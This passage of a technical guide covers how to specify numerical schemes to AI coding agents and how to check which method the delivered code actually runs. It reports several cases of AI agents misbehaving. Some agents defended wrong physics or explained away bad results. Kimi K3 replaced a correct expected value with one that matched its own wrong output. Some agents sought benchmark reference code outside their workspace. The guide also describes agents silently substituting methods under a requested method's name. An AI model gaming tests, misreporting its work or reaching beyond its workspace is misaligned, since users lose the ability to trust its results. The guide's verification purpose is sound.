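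| Boundaries | "insulated sides" | Zero flux, with a second-order formula at the edge |

The request needs to state the order of accuracy for each term because a program can use a second-order formula for diffusion and first-order upwind differences for transport. The Journal of Fluids Engineering counts schemes that blend first- and second-order formulas as first-order, unless the authors show that numerical diffusion doesn't overwhelm physical diffusion.

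The stopping tolerance is easy to forget. In two late builds of the reactor model, stray points appeared on the current-voltage curve because the convergence criteria were too loose to exclude partly solved points. The users spotted the stray points on the plots, and both agents then tightened the tolerance.

Naming a library routine settles most of the list, but it also means accepting the routine's defaults unless the request overrides them. SciPy's `Radau` is a specific fifth-order implicit method, but it uses the loose default tolerances unless the user changes them. CVODE, a widely used solver described in SUNDIALS's *Mathematical Considerations*, uses Newton's method by default but also accepts other equation solvers, including fixed-point iteration. SciPy's `LSODA` switches between a non-stiff and a stiff method as it runs, so a user who names it is accepting that the method may change.

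### What the agent may change without asking

BioSimulators' *Standard command-line applications and Python APIs for biosimulation tools* defines a ten-level scale for how freely a biology simulation program may substitute another algorithm when it doesn't support the requested one. The strictest level, `NONE`, requires the program to stop with an error. `SAME_MATH` allows a mathematically equivalent algorithm if the program issues a warning, and `ANY` allows any algorithm the program has.

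The fourth level, `SIMILAR_APPROXIMATIONS`, lets a program replace CVODE with the Fehlberg method, an explicit Runge–Kutta pair. On a stiff model, that could lengthen a run from seconds to hours. The recommended default, level eight, is looser still. BioSimulators also recommends that the program ignore the original algorithm's parameters after a swap, since they may mean something else in the new one, so the user's tolerances can be lost too. The KiSAO catalogue of simulation algorithms includes a matrix of which ones can replace which, but a user with a stiff problem needs a stricter test, because a similar algorithm may not handle stiffness well.

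A workable test for whether a change needs permission is whether it alters the discrete equations or how accurately the program solves them. The reactor agents' choice of automatic differentiation did neither, and a request can leave such choices open. Changes to the time-stepping formula, the tolerances or the grid should need permission.

### One request, written twice

Suppose the chemist writes:

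> Simulate the Brusselator on a 32 by 32 grid from t = 0 to 11.5 and plot the concentrations. The problem is stiff, so use a stable scheme with an appropriate time step, and use an implicit method where necessary. Keep it fast.

An explicit Euler loop with a step of 0.00002 could arguably satisfy every sentence of the request. The step is just below the stability limit, so the loop is stable and doesn't need an implicit solve. The run takes 575,000 steps, but each one is quick, so it might finish in a minute or two, and the plot would be correct. The problem appears when the chemist moves to a 128 by 128 grid, where the explicit loop needs 16 times as many steps on 16 times as many points. If the agent hard-coded the step, the run becomes unstable instead.

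A precise version might read:

```
PROBLEM
U_t = 1 + U^2 V - 4.4 U + 10 (U_xx + U_yy) + s
V_t = 3.4 U - U^2 V + 10 (V_xx + V_yy)
s = 5 within 0.1 of the point (0.3, 0.6) once t >= 1.1, otherwise 0.
Unit square, periodic in x and y, t = 0 to 11.5.
At t = 0: U = 22 (y(1-y))^1.5 and V = 27 (x(1-x))^1.5.
```

The required method discretizes space with the second-order five-point Laplacian on 32 x 32 points, spaced 1/32 apart. It advances time with the variable-step, variable-order BDF method in SUNDIALS CVODE, with a maximum order of 5. Diffusion and reaction are both evaluated at the new time. The implicit equations must be solved by Newton iteration with both terms in the Jacobian, not by fixed-point iteration, and CVODE's nonlinear convergence coefficient must stay at 0.1. CVODE's own error test controls the steps, with rtol = 1e-6 and atol = 1e-8. A step must end at t = 1.1, and the integrator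 must restart there.

FREE TO CHANGE
Programming language, linear solver, how the Jacobian is computed
and stored, plotting.

STOP AND ASK
Ask me before changing anything under REQUIRED METHOD, even if CVODE won't install, a solve fails or the run is too slow. Show me the error instead of a working substitute. If CVODE fails, the program must stop, with no automatic fallback. If you think this method is wrong for the problem, tell me first.

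REPORT
Keep a log of departures: what I asked for, what the code does, why.
Repeat it at the top of your final reply, or write "none".
After each run, print from the solver's own counters, as totals for
the whole run: method, accepted steps, rejected steps, Newton
iterations, Newton failures.
```

The request specifies the grid spacing because 32 points placed from 0 to 1 inclusive would be 1/31 apart, which would weaken the diffusion term by about 6%. The restart at t = 1.1 keeps the solver from stepping across the moment when the source switches on. Restarting CVODE also resets its counters, so the request specifies totals.

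The "stop and ask" list covers the situations where an agent might drop the requested method. The ban on fallbacks would also rule out `LSODA` unless the user makes an exception.

A request can ask the agent to report the number of Newton iterations and rejected steps. An explicit loop has no Newton iterations, and a fixed-step loop never rejects a step, so an agent that has substituted either one must leave a count blank, admit the change or invent a number. However, the request has to ask for counts that the library records. For `Radau`, SciPy counts rate evaluations, Jacobian evaluations and matrix factorisations, but not rejected steps or Newton iterations. A printed method name is weak evidence by itself, because the agent can type any name into the program.

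No published experiment has tested whether a request like this makes an agent stick to the named integrator. The evidence that specification helps comes from projects whose specifications were mostly equations.

### Builds from an 18-section guide

The guide for the reactor model had 18 sections. Castro and colleagues wrote out each equation instead of referring to it by name, listed every constant with its units and source, and specified the discretisation and a damped Newton solver. They also described likely failures and how to fix them. The agent built the model in five stages, increasing from 400 to 1,480 unknowns. After each stage it had to produce prescribed checks and plots, and a person decided whether it could continue.

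Three supervised builds with Claude Opus 5 agreed with an equivalent model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, to within 0.7% of the peak current, and with one another to within 0.04%. Six more agents, three of them running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, then worked from the finished guide with no human input and produced virtually the same curves. The fitted exchange current density averaged 106.47 amperes per square metre in the supervised builds, 106.56 in the autonomous Opus builds and 106.51 in the Sonnet ones.

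The agents had some help in reaching that number, since their project memory contained results from earlier builds, including an exchange current density of about 106.5, and the guide listed expected values for its checks. Castro and colleagues respond, fairly convincingly, that quantities with no stated target agreed just as closely and that a tenth build without the memory gave 106.59.

It is harder to tell how much the guide contributed to the success. Builds from early versions of the guide varied considerably, but the team moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 while improving it and reports no comparison builds without a guide. Four of the five researchers have also applied for a patent on the workflow. The agreement is still impressive for a stiff, strongly coupled model and shows that a mature guide can make separate builds nearly identical.

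### Directives instead of background

The graphene project compared different ways of prompting the assistants. Neither assistant ever produced a converging simulation from a single prompt for the complete furnace model. Chiang and He then divided the work into six stages, each with a numerical criterion for passing, and ran the sequence with and without four directives drawn from the literature. One directive required the density-weighted transport term.

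| Prompts needed | GPT, no directives | GPT, directives | Claude, no directives | Claude, directives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6, surface reactions | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The directives cut the number of prompts in the final stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. These percentages come from one researcher and one problem, and the GPT version changed partway through the final stage done without directives. The researcher may also have improved with practice. The prompt counts don't include time spent reading the literature and writing the directives.

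Both assistants also followed a constraint more reliably when it was phrased as a requirement ("species transport must use ...") than as background information. Chiang and He now recommend writing out the whole transport equation, including the diffusion term that the original directive had left open, and naming the incorrect form that the agent must not use. A user could specify a time-stepper the same way by writing "evaluate diffusion at the new time; do not take it from the previous step".

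The assistants made different choices where the directives didn't specify one. GPT wrote the deposition rate in terms of partial pressure and Claude in terms of concentration, so their rate constants have different units and can't be compared directly. A directive can also require a property without giving the formula. One of the four required a bounded equation for surface coverage, and Claude's code used an exact exponential update, which moves the coverage part of the way towards its steady value and can't overshoot at any step length.

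With the directives, every stage file that either assistant generated converged on its first run. But the three surface-reaction errors that Claude defended also occurred with the directives, and GPT explained away a result in which the reaction consumed almost no methane. Chiang and He conclude that both kinds of failure they identify, wrong physics that looks plausible and wrong values that pass unnoticed from stage to stage, persist even with directives.

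The stage criteria also missed an error. GPT's inlet velocity was about four times too high, but it passed its stage because the criterion covered the shape of the flow and not its speed. The error remained through 13 more prompts. A criterion for a numerical method can fail in the same way if it requires only a smooth or stable result.

### Checking code against a mistaken specification

An agent could write the specification itself by restating the request in a structured form, then check its code against it. Song and colleagues tested this for equations in the repair experiment on MooseBench. Each of seven models first listed the terms, coefficients and conditions it found in the request, then wrote the input file. Every model had one chance to correct its file, under different kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model compared the file with its own list, and in another, the verifier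 made that comparison and reported the mismatches.

The file's score, from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of checks it passes when compared with the expert's version. The table shows how much better or worse the verifier's feedback did than the model's self-check.

| Model | Checked against the model's own list | Checked against the expert's specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
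| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.017 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.011 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.024 | Not tested |

The results for GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-14B in the middle column are too small to distinguish from zero. The three models whose scores clearly fell usually did worse because they replaced correct values with wrong ones. For example, if a model had misread a conductivity of 30 as 3 but written 30 in the file, the verifier reported a mismatch and the model changed the 30 to 3. GPT-5.4 mini's repaired file scored below its original in 35 cases, and 28 of them followed this pattern. Running the files would not have revealed the harm, since slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the verifier's feedback than after the self-check.

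Song and colleagues then corrected the errors in these three models' lists, a third at a time. The verifier's advantage grew at every step and ended positive for all three. The models' own checks improved much less with the same corrected list. GPT-5.4 had the most accurate lists of the seven models, but the verifier's feedback still hurt it, so a few wrong entries can make a mostly correct specification harmful.

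These lists had no entry for the integrator, so applying the result to numerical schemes is an inference. If it does apply, it would help to ask the agent to restate the method before it writes any code, and to correct the restatement by hand. An error is much easier to fix at that point than after the agent has built a program and its tests around it.

### Errors that every build will copy

People make mistakes in specifications too. Song and colleagues had to correct the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their 220 expert references.

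A slip in a time-stepping formula could pass unnoticed, as the diffusion error planted throughout the reactor guide did. The second-order BDF method with a fixed step is

yₙ₊₁ = (4/3)yₙ − (1/3)yₙ₋₁ + (2/3)h f(yₙ₊₁)

If the user leaves out the 2/3 before h, the code applies the same method to y′ = 1.5f(y), so the solution evolves 50% too fast. The code is still implicit and stable, and it reaches the correct steady state. Comparing the output of several agents would not reveal the error if they all followed the formula as written, because their results would be identical.

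It helps to give the formula, the method's name and a citation in the request, because a slip in one will contradict the others. The request should also tell the agent to report any contradiction instead of resolving it silently. For errors that are consistent throughout, Castro and colleagues recommend an outside reference, such as an independent implementation or a measurement not used in the fit. They found silent errors in their own guide by using a COMSOL model.

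Labels can also weaken a correct specification, as "performance multipliers" did in the reactor guide. An implicit solver is partly a performance feature because it allows longer time steps, but a request that gives speed as the only reason for using one may lead an agent to offer a fast explicit loop. The chemist could instead write that the solver must remain stable when the grid is refined to 128 by 128 points.

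### When the requested method is the wrong one

An agent that follows a strict request will also repeat the user's mistakes, such as choosing BDF for an undamped oscillator or adaptive steps for a molecular simulation. The AIAA recommends at least second-order accuracy in time, so if a user requests implicit Euler, which is first-order, and the agent uses it, reviewers may question the results.

Strict instructions can have drawbacks even when the method is sound. If the reactor agents had followed the guide exactly, they would have done a lot of extra work with no gain in speed. Castro and colleagues expect that future models may need less detailed instructions. A rule to stop and ask can also leave an overnight run idle until morning, though the agent can use the time for work that doesn't depend on the answer.

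It is safer to keep the requirements strict and make it easy for the agent to object, as the precise request does by inviting it to challenge the method before it starts. With looser requirements, the agent would again decide alone which changes matter. Explaining the reason for each choice also helps. An agent that knows the chemist wants an implicit solver in order to use finer grids can judge whether a stabilised explicit method would also work and, if so, propose it.

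The length of the request should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. For a quick calculation, two sentences remove most of the risk: "Use SciPy's `solve_ivp` with `method='BDF'`, `rtol=1e-6` and `atol=1e-8`. Don't change the method or add a fallback without asking me."

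## Checking which scheme the code runs

A user who doubts the method name that a program prints can check the code itself. The checks range from a few minutes of reading to several extra runs.

### Signs in the source

Every scheme has parts it can't work without, and a reader can look for them without following the rest of the program.

| Requested method | What the code must contain | What can mislead a reader |
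| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit | A solve for the new state, either a linear system or a Newton loop around one | A function name or comment containing "implicit" |
| Adaptive steps | An error estimate, and a branch that rejects a step without advancing the time | A tolerance that nothing uses |
| Finite elements | Basis functions on each cell, and assembly, a loop that adds each cell's contribution to one global system | A triangular mesh used only for plotting |
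| Spectral | Fourier transforms, or a matrix that links every point to every other | A transform used only to plot the result |

If a library supplies the method, these parts are inside the library, so the line to check is the library call, including its method name and options.

This function has a convincing name and description:

```
def crank_nicolson_step(u, dt, dx, a):
    """Second-order, unconditionally stable."""
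    old = laplacian(u, dx)
    u_new = u + dt * a * old
    new = laplacian(u, dx)
    return u + 0.5 * dt * a * (old + new)
```

The line that computes `new` uses `u` where it should use `u_new`, so the two Laplacians are equal and the function returns `u + dt * a * old`, an explicit Euler step. A linter, which checks code without running it, would report that `u_new` is never used.

Correcting that line still doesn't produce Crank–Nicolson. It produces Heun's method, which is second-order but explicit and has the same stability limit as explicit Euler on this equation. In Crank–Nicolson the unknown state is multiplied by a matrix:

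(I − ½ dt a D) u_new = (I + ½ dt a D) u

Here D is the matrix that computes the Laplacian and I is the identity matrix. Nothing in the function solves such a system.

Code can run an implicit scheme without calling a solver, though. In a Fourier code for the heat equation, implicit Euler only has to divide each wave's amplitude by 1 + a k² dt, where a is the diffusivity, k is the wavenumber and dt is the time step. An explicit method's name can also mislead. Adkins and Ivanov (2026), in *FLUCS*, describe a plasma-turbulence code that offers RK4 and two other explicit schemes but advances the linear terms with a matrix exponential, which removes much of the stability limit those terms would impose.

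Reading code is easier with two versions to compare. Castro and colleagues report that an agent found the reactor guide's two conflicting diffusion formulas only when a user told it to compare two builds whose currents clearly differed.

### Whether that code ran

A file can contain a correct solver while the program calls a different one. The quickest test is to put `raise RuntimeError` on the first line of the solver function. If the program still finishes normally, the result didn't depend on that function. Similarly, a program that accepts `method="nonsense"` without an error is probably ignoring that setting.

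Fallbacks need special attention:

```
try:
    sol = solve_ivp(f, span, y0, method="BDF", jac=jac)
    if not sol.success:
        raise RuntimeError(sol.message)
    y = sol.y[:, -1]
except Exception:
    y = euler_loop(f, span, y0, n=2000)
```

The last two lines catch every error, not just a failed solve, so a typo in `jac` would also send the program to the explicit loop, perhaps on every run. Deleting the handler and running the program again shows whether the program needed it. Either way, the handler should stay deleted, because a harder run could trigger it if it were restored.

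The check on `sol.success` also matters because SciPy can report a failed step with a status code of −1 without raising an error. A script that ignores the status could present the last stored state as the final one, although it comes from before the requested end time.

Unused options are another clue that the code runs a different scheme. If an agent changes `BDF` to `RK45` but leaves `jac=jac` in the call, SciPy warns that the argument has no effect. Programs built on PETSc often take their settings from the command line, where a misspelled option can leave the default method in place. The manual of PISM, an ice-sheet model, suggests `-options_left`, which makes each run report the options that PETSc didn't use. A PETSc warning about an unused option can be harmless. Croucher (2024), in *PETSc options*, received one for `-v`, a request for the version number that the program had read itself.

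Solver counters give more direct evidence of which scheme ran. SciPy returns `nlu`, the number of matrix factorisations, which is zero for `RK45` and positive for a normal `BDF` or `Radau` run. This is a better sign than the number of Jacobian evaluations, which can be zero for an implicit method if the user supplies a constant Jacobian. `LSODA` is an exception because its SciPy wrapper can return zero for both counts even when the solver has used its implicit method.

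A zero in Julia's solver statistics also needs interpreting. *ODE solver stats*, a question on the language's forum, includes a printout with 37 accepted steps, 222 linear solves and no nonlinear iterations. That is six linear solves per step, which fits a Rosenbrock method, not an explicit one. The printout also shows no rejected steps, but this can happen with an adaptive solver on an easy problem. SciML's *Solution Handling* lists a separate counter for fixed-point iterations, the kind that fail on stiff problems. KPP generates chemistry solvers, and its *Integrator status (ISTATUS and RSTATUS)* documentation warns that the count of rejected steps leaves out those at the very beginning.

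If the agent wrote the solver, it also wrote the counters. The user can get independent evidence by recording each call to the function that computes the rate of change:

```
calls = []
def logged_f(t, y):
    calls.append(t)
    return f(t, y)
```

With a step of 0.1, the recorded times identify many methods:

| Method | First recorded times |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| RK4 | 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, then 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 |
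| RK4 with the wrong stage times | 0, 0, 0, 0, then 0.1 four times |
| Implicit Euler with Newton's method | 0.1 several times, then 0.2 several times |
| Adaptive Runge–Kutta | Uneven gaps, with a jump back after each rejected step |

A solver that estimates its Jacobian numerically also makes bursts of calls at a single time, each with a slightly changed state.

On a large problem, the time per step can also indicate which scheme the code runs. The three schemes in FLUCS evaluate the terms that take longest to compute once, three times and four times per step. Adkins and Ivanov found that the time per step rose roughly in those proportions. Measuring the order would not have distinguished two of the schemes, because both are third-order.

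### Measuring the order

Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four tests of a code from weakest to strictest. An expert can judge whether the output looks right, measure the error, check that the error shrinks on finer grids, or check that it shrinks at the expected rate. The last test is the most sensitive to coding mistakes. For a time-stepper, it takes two runs and a known solution:

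p = log₂(error at h / error at h/2)

This table shows the formula applied to y′ = −y from t = 0 to 1, with y(0) = 1. A minus sign means the computed value is below the exact one.

| Method | Error at h = 0.1 | At h = 0.05 | At h = 0.025 | p, first pair | p, second pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | −0.0192 | −0.0094 | −0.0046 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Implicit Euler | +0.0177 | +0.0090 | +0.0046 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
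| Crank–Nicolson | −0.00031 | −0.000077 | −0.000019 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Heun (explicit) | +0.00066 | +0.00016 | +0.000039 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| RK4 | +3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | +2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.06 | 4.03 |

The order distinguishes explicit Euler from Crank–Nicolson, but not the two Euler methods from each other or Crank–Nicolson from Heun, so the corrected version of the function above would pass an order check. The signs of the errors distinguish the methods in each of those pairs. *Rigorous Code Verification* makes a related point about PDE codes, that some bugs show up only if the tester checks the order and also compares the error on a particular grid with its theoretical value.

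Most real problems have no known solution. Three runs are then enough, because differences between results can replace the errors:

p = log₂((result at h − result at h/2) / (result at h/2 − result at h/4))

The explicit Euler results are 0.34868, 0.35849 and 0.36323. Their differences are 0.00981 and 0.00475, which gives p = 1.05.

The user can also construct a problem with a known solution. In this technique, the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks a solution first and adds whatever source term makes it correct. For u_t = u_xx + u², one could choose u = 2 + sin(2πx) cos t. The required source is

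s = u_t − u_xx − u² = −sin(2πx) sin t + 4π² sin(2πx) cos t − u²

The program then solves u_t = u_xx + u² + s, and the user compares its output with the chosen u. Roy recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, chosen so that no derivative is zero everywhere and no term dominates the equation.

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) says the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Roy notes that it generally can't find mistakes that affect only efficiency or robustness. Replacing implicit Euler with explicit Euler is such a change if the test uses a stable time step, so the swap can pass even a careful manufactured-solution test.

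To check an adaptive solver, which has no fixed step to halve, the user can tighten its tolerance and count the steps. SciPy's RK45 controls the error of its fourth-order formula, which in a single step of size h is proportional to h⁵. Making the tolerance 1,000 times tighter should therefore multiply the number of steps by about 1000^(1/5), or four. A fixed-step loop takes the same number of steps as before. An adaptive explicit solver on a stiff problem takes nearly the same number, because stability, not the tolerance, limits its step size.

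### Runs that separate schemes

A scheme's order describes how its error shrinks as the step size becomes small, but the practical differences between schemes often appear with large steps, on long runs or at new settings. The following runs test for differences under those conditions.

**Raising the stiffness without changing the step** can reveal an explicit solver in seconds. Suppose the chemist receives an explicit Brusselator loop with a hard-coded step of 0.00002. At the requested diffusion coefficient of 10, the sawtooth error shrinks to 0.64 of its size at each step. At 20, it grows by a factor of 2.3 per step, so rounding error overwhelms the solution in about 45 steps. If the explicit program calculates its own stable step, the solution won't blow up, but the number of steps will double. An implicit solver's step count should change much less. If a solver stops with a message about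 a failed Newton iteration, it hasn't failed this test, because explicit methods don't use Newton iteration.

One way to check the scheme is to refine the grid while keeping the time step fixed. In a diffusion problem, halving the grid spacing has the same effect as multiplying the diffusion coefficient by four. This run is especially useful if the user already plans to refine the grid.

**Tracking a conserved quantity over a longer run can help show which scheme the code uses.** For an oscillator with about 12.6 steps per period, the energy under the Verlet method swings within a band of about 7% but doesn't drift. RK4 looks better at first because it loses only 2.6% of the energy in ten periods. After 100 periods it has lost 23%, while the Verlet band is no wider than before.

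The user should test the code at parameter values the agent hasn't seen, because the galaxy code's tuned constant passed every test at the settings used to tune it. Some changes have a known effect, so checking them requires no reference solution. For example, if a flow carries a pulse along without changing its shape, doubling the speed and halving the run time must give the same result. The earlier upwind example fails this test with a grid spacing of 0.01 and a time step of 0.005, because numerical diffusion reduces the pulse to 58% of its height at speed 1, while the pulse keeps its full height at speed 2.

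### False alarms

A correct program can give a lower value of p than expected, either because of order reduction on stiff problems or because the errors are already very small. RK4 applied to y′ = −y with h = 0.001 has an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the size of the accumulated rounding error, so halving the step again no longer gives a useful estimate of p. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which presents a generator of finite-difference codes, tested six schemes of orders 2 to 12 and found an anomaly only in the twelfth-order results, probably because the errors had reached the limit of machine precision.

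Roy advises keeping rounding error and the error from unfinished iterations at least 100 times smaller than the error being measured. By that standard, if Newton's method leaves an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the result, total errors below 10⁻⁴ are too small to use for calculating the order of accuracy.

When code solves a PDE, the grid's error can hide the time-stepper's. Suppose the grid contributes an error of 0.01 and the time-stepper contributes 0.001, which falls to 0.0005 when the time step is halved. The total error falls only from 0.0110 to 0.0105, so p appears to be 0.07. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) notes that convergence to the exact solution requires refining both the grid and the time step. To test the time-stepper alone, the user can keep the grid fixed and apply the three-run formula. The grid's error cancels in the differences between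 runs, which are 0.0005 and 0.00025 here, so p is 1.

A jump in y′ can also make the measured order p wrong. For example, if y′ is 0 until t = 0.31 and 1 afterwards, a correct RK4 program run to t = 1 has errors of 0.0067, 0.0017 and 0.0058 at steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The first pair of errors gives p = 2 and the second gives p = −1.8, because the error depends on where the jump falls within a step. Measuring the order on a stretch where the solution is smooth avoids this problem, as does making every run end a step at the jump.

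### False passes

A convergence plot can show the requested order even when the code runs a simpler scheme. If an explicit Euler code for the heat equation quarters its time step each time the grid spacing is halved, as stability requires, the time error and the grid error both fall by a factor of four. A plot against grid spacing then shows second order, as it would for Crank–Nicolson. Halving only the time step, on a fixed grid, distinguishes the two schemes, because the time error falls by a factor of about two for explicit Euler and about four for Crank–Nicolson.

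A reference solution from the same code is convenient but can hide a wrong equation. In a teaching script for explicit Euler, Goodman (2026) treats a run with 50,000 steps as the truth and plots the errors of runs with up to 4,000. This works if the program is correct. The damped explicit Euler update from earlier runs at half speed, so on y′ = −y it converges to 0.607 at t = 1 instead of the true value, 0.368. Measured against the code's own finest run, the errors appear to be only 0.008 and 0.004 at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.05, and the order appears to be 1, as expected for explicit Euler.

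The reference must also be much finer than the runs compared with it. If the user compares runs at h and h/2 with one at h/4, a first-order method appears to have order 1.6.

Hamdi and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on tests written by the agent that wrote the solver, although these are the most convenient tests to use. In 70.3% of the 249 failed submissions they examined, the agent treated general properties as proof that the numbers were right. GLM-5.2, for example, accepted a solver partly because its stiffness matrix was symmetric. Kimi K3 wrote down a correct expected stress, then replaced it with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In 6.0% of the cases, the agent changed the code after testing and didn't test it again, so the user should run the checks on the delivered files.

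In one of their successful runs, a separate tester found an error that a comparison with an exact solution had missed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a solver for a rubber-like material that matched the exact solution to about 10⁻¹¹, but that solution was a uniform stretch. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes. In one test, it moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior by that amount too. An interior point ended up in the wrong place, and Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative in the basis functions.

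At least one expected value used to test the code should come from outside the project, and the agent shouldn't be able to read it. In preliminary runs, Hamdi and colleagues saw agents try to find the benchmark's reference code outside their workspace. Roy warns against relying on a comparison with a second, unverified code, and adds that codes based on related algorithms can share systematic errors. Two solvers written by the same language model might likewise reflect the same misunderstanding.

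Automatic repair doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026), CodePDE repairs crashes and invalid numbers, then refines programs based on their measured performance. A substituted scheme that runs quickly and accurately on the test problem would not trigger a repair.

### From the requested method to a revealing run

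Most of these runs need the real equation replaced with a small test equation, so it helps to ask the agent to keep the time-stepper in a separate function. The test has to call the same function as the production run.

| Requested method | Likely replacement | Cheapest revealing run | Reading for the requested method | Reading for the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit Euler | Explicit Euler | y′ = −Ly from y = 1, ten steps with Lh = 10 | About 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 billion |
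| Crank–Nicolson | Explicit Euler or Heun | The same | 0.017 | 3.5 billion or more |
| SciPy's `BDF` or `Radau` | `RK45` | Any short run, printing `nlu` | Above zero | Zero |
| Adaptive RK45 | Fixed-step loop | A non-stiff problem with a tolerance 1,000 times tighter | About four times as many steps | The same number of steps |
| RK4 | Explicit Euler, or RK4 with wrong stage times | y′ = cos t, halving the step | Error falls 16-fold | Error falls 2-fold |
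| Verlet | RK4 | Oscillator, 12.6 steps per period, 100 periods | Energy stays within a 7% band | 23% of the energy lost |
| Linear finite elements | Five-point differences | Steady heat flow with T = x on the boundary, after moving one interior mesh point | T = x at every mesh point | The program has no way to move the point, or gives a wrong value there |
| Fourier method | Central differences | Slope of e^(sin x) with 16 and then 32 points | Error below a millionth, then at rounding level | Errors of 0.09 and 0.026 |
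| High-resolution transport | First-order upwind | A moving pulse at double the speed for half the time | Nearly the same profile | A clearly different height |
| Conservative finite volumes | Differences in the non-conservative form | A shock from 2 down to 1, run to t = 1 on a fine grid | Shock has moved 1.5 | Shock has moved about 1.44 |

### When the check fails but the answer is accurate enough

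A failed check shows that the user didn't get the requested scheme, but it doesn't by itself settle whether to keep the code. To decide that, the user should compare the substitute with the requested method, or with an independent reference solution, at the settings of the hardest run they plan, rather than rely on the test the code has already passed. The reactor team similarly benchmarked the agents' replacement components before adopting them.

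If the substitute is good enough, the function's name, its comments and any written description of the method need correcting. A paper can't report Crank–Nicolson results from an explicit Euler code, however accurate they are. The program should also enforce the limit that the new scheme brings with it. For explicit Euler with diffusion in two dimensions, two lines are enough:

```
if dt > dx**2 / (4 * D):
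    raise ValueError("Explicit scheme: time step too long")
```

If the user expects to need finer grids, stiffer reactions or much longer runs, it is better to have the agent implement the requested method now, while there is an accurate result to compare it with. If the agent described the substitute as the requested method, the user should also check its other claims about the code, starting with those about tolerances and convergence tests.
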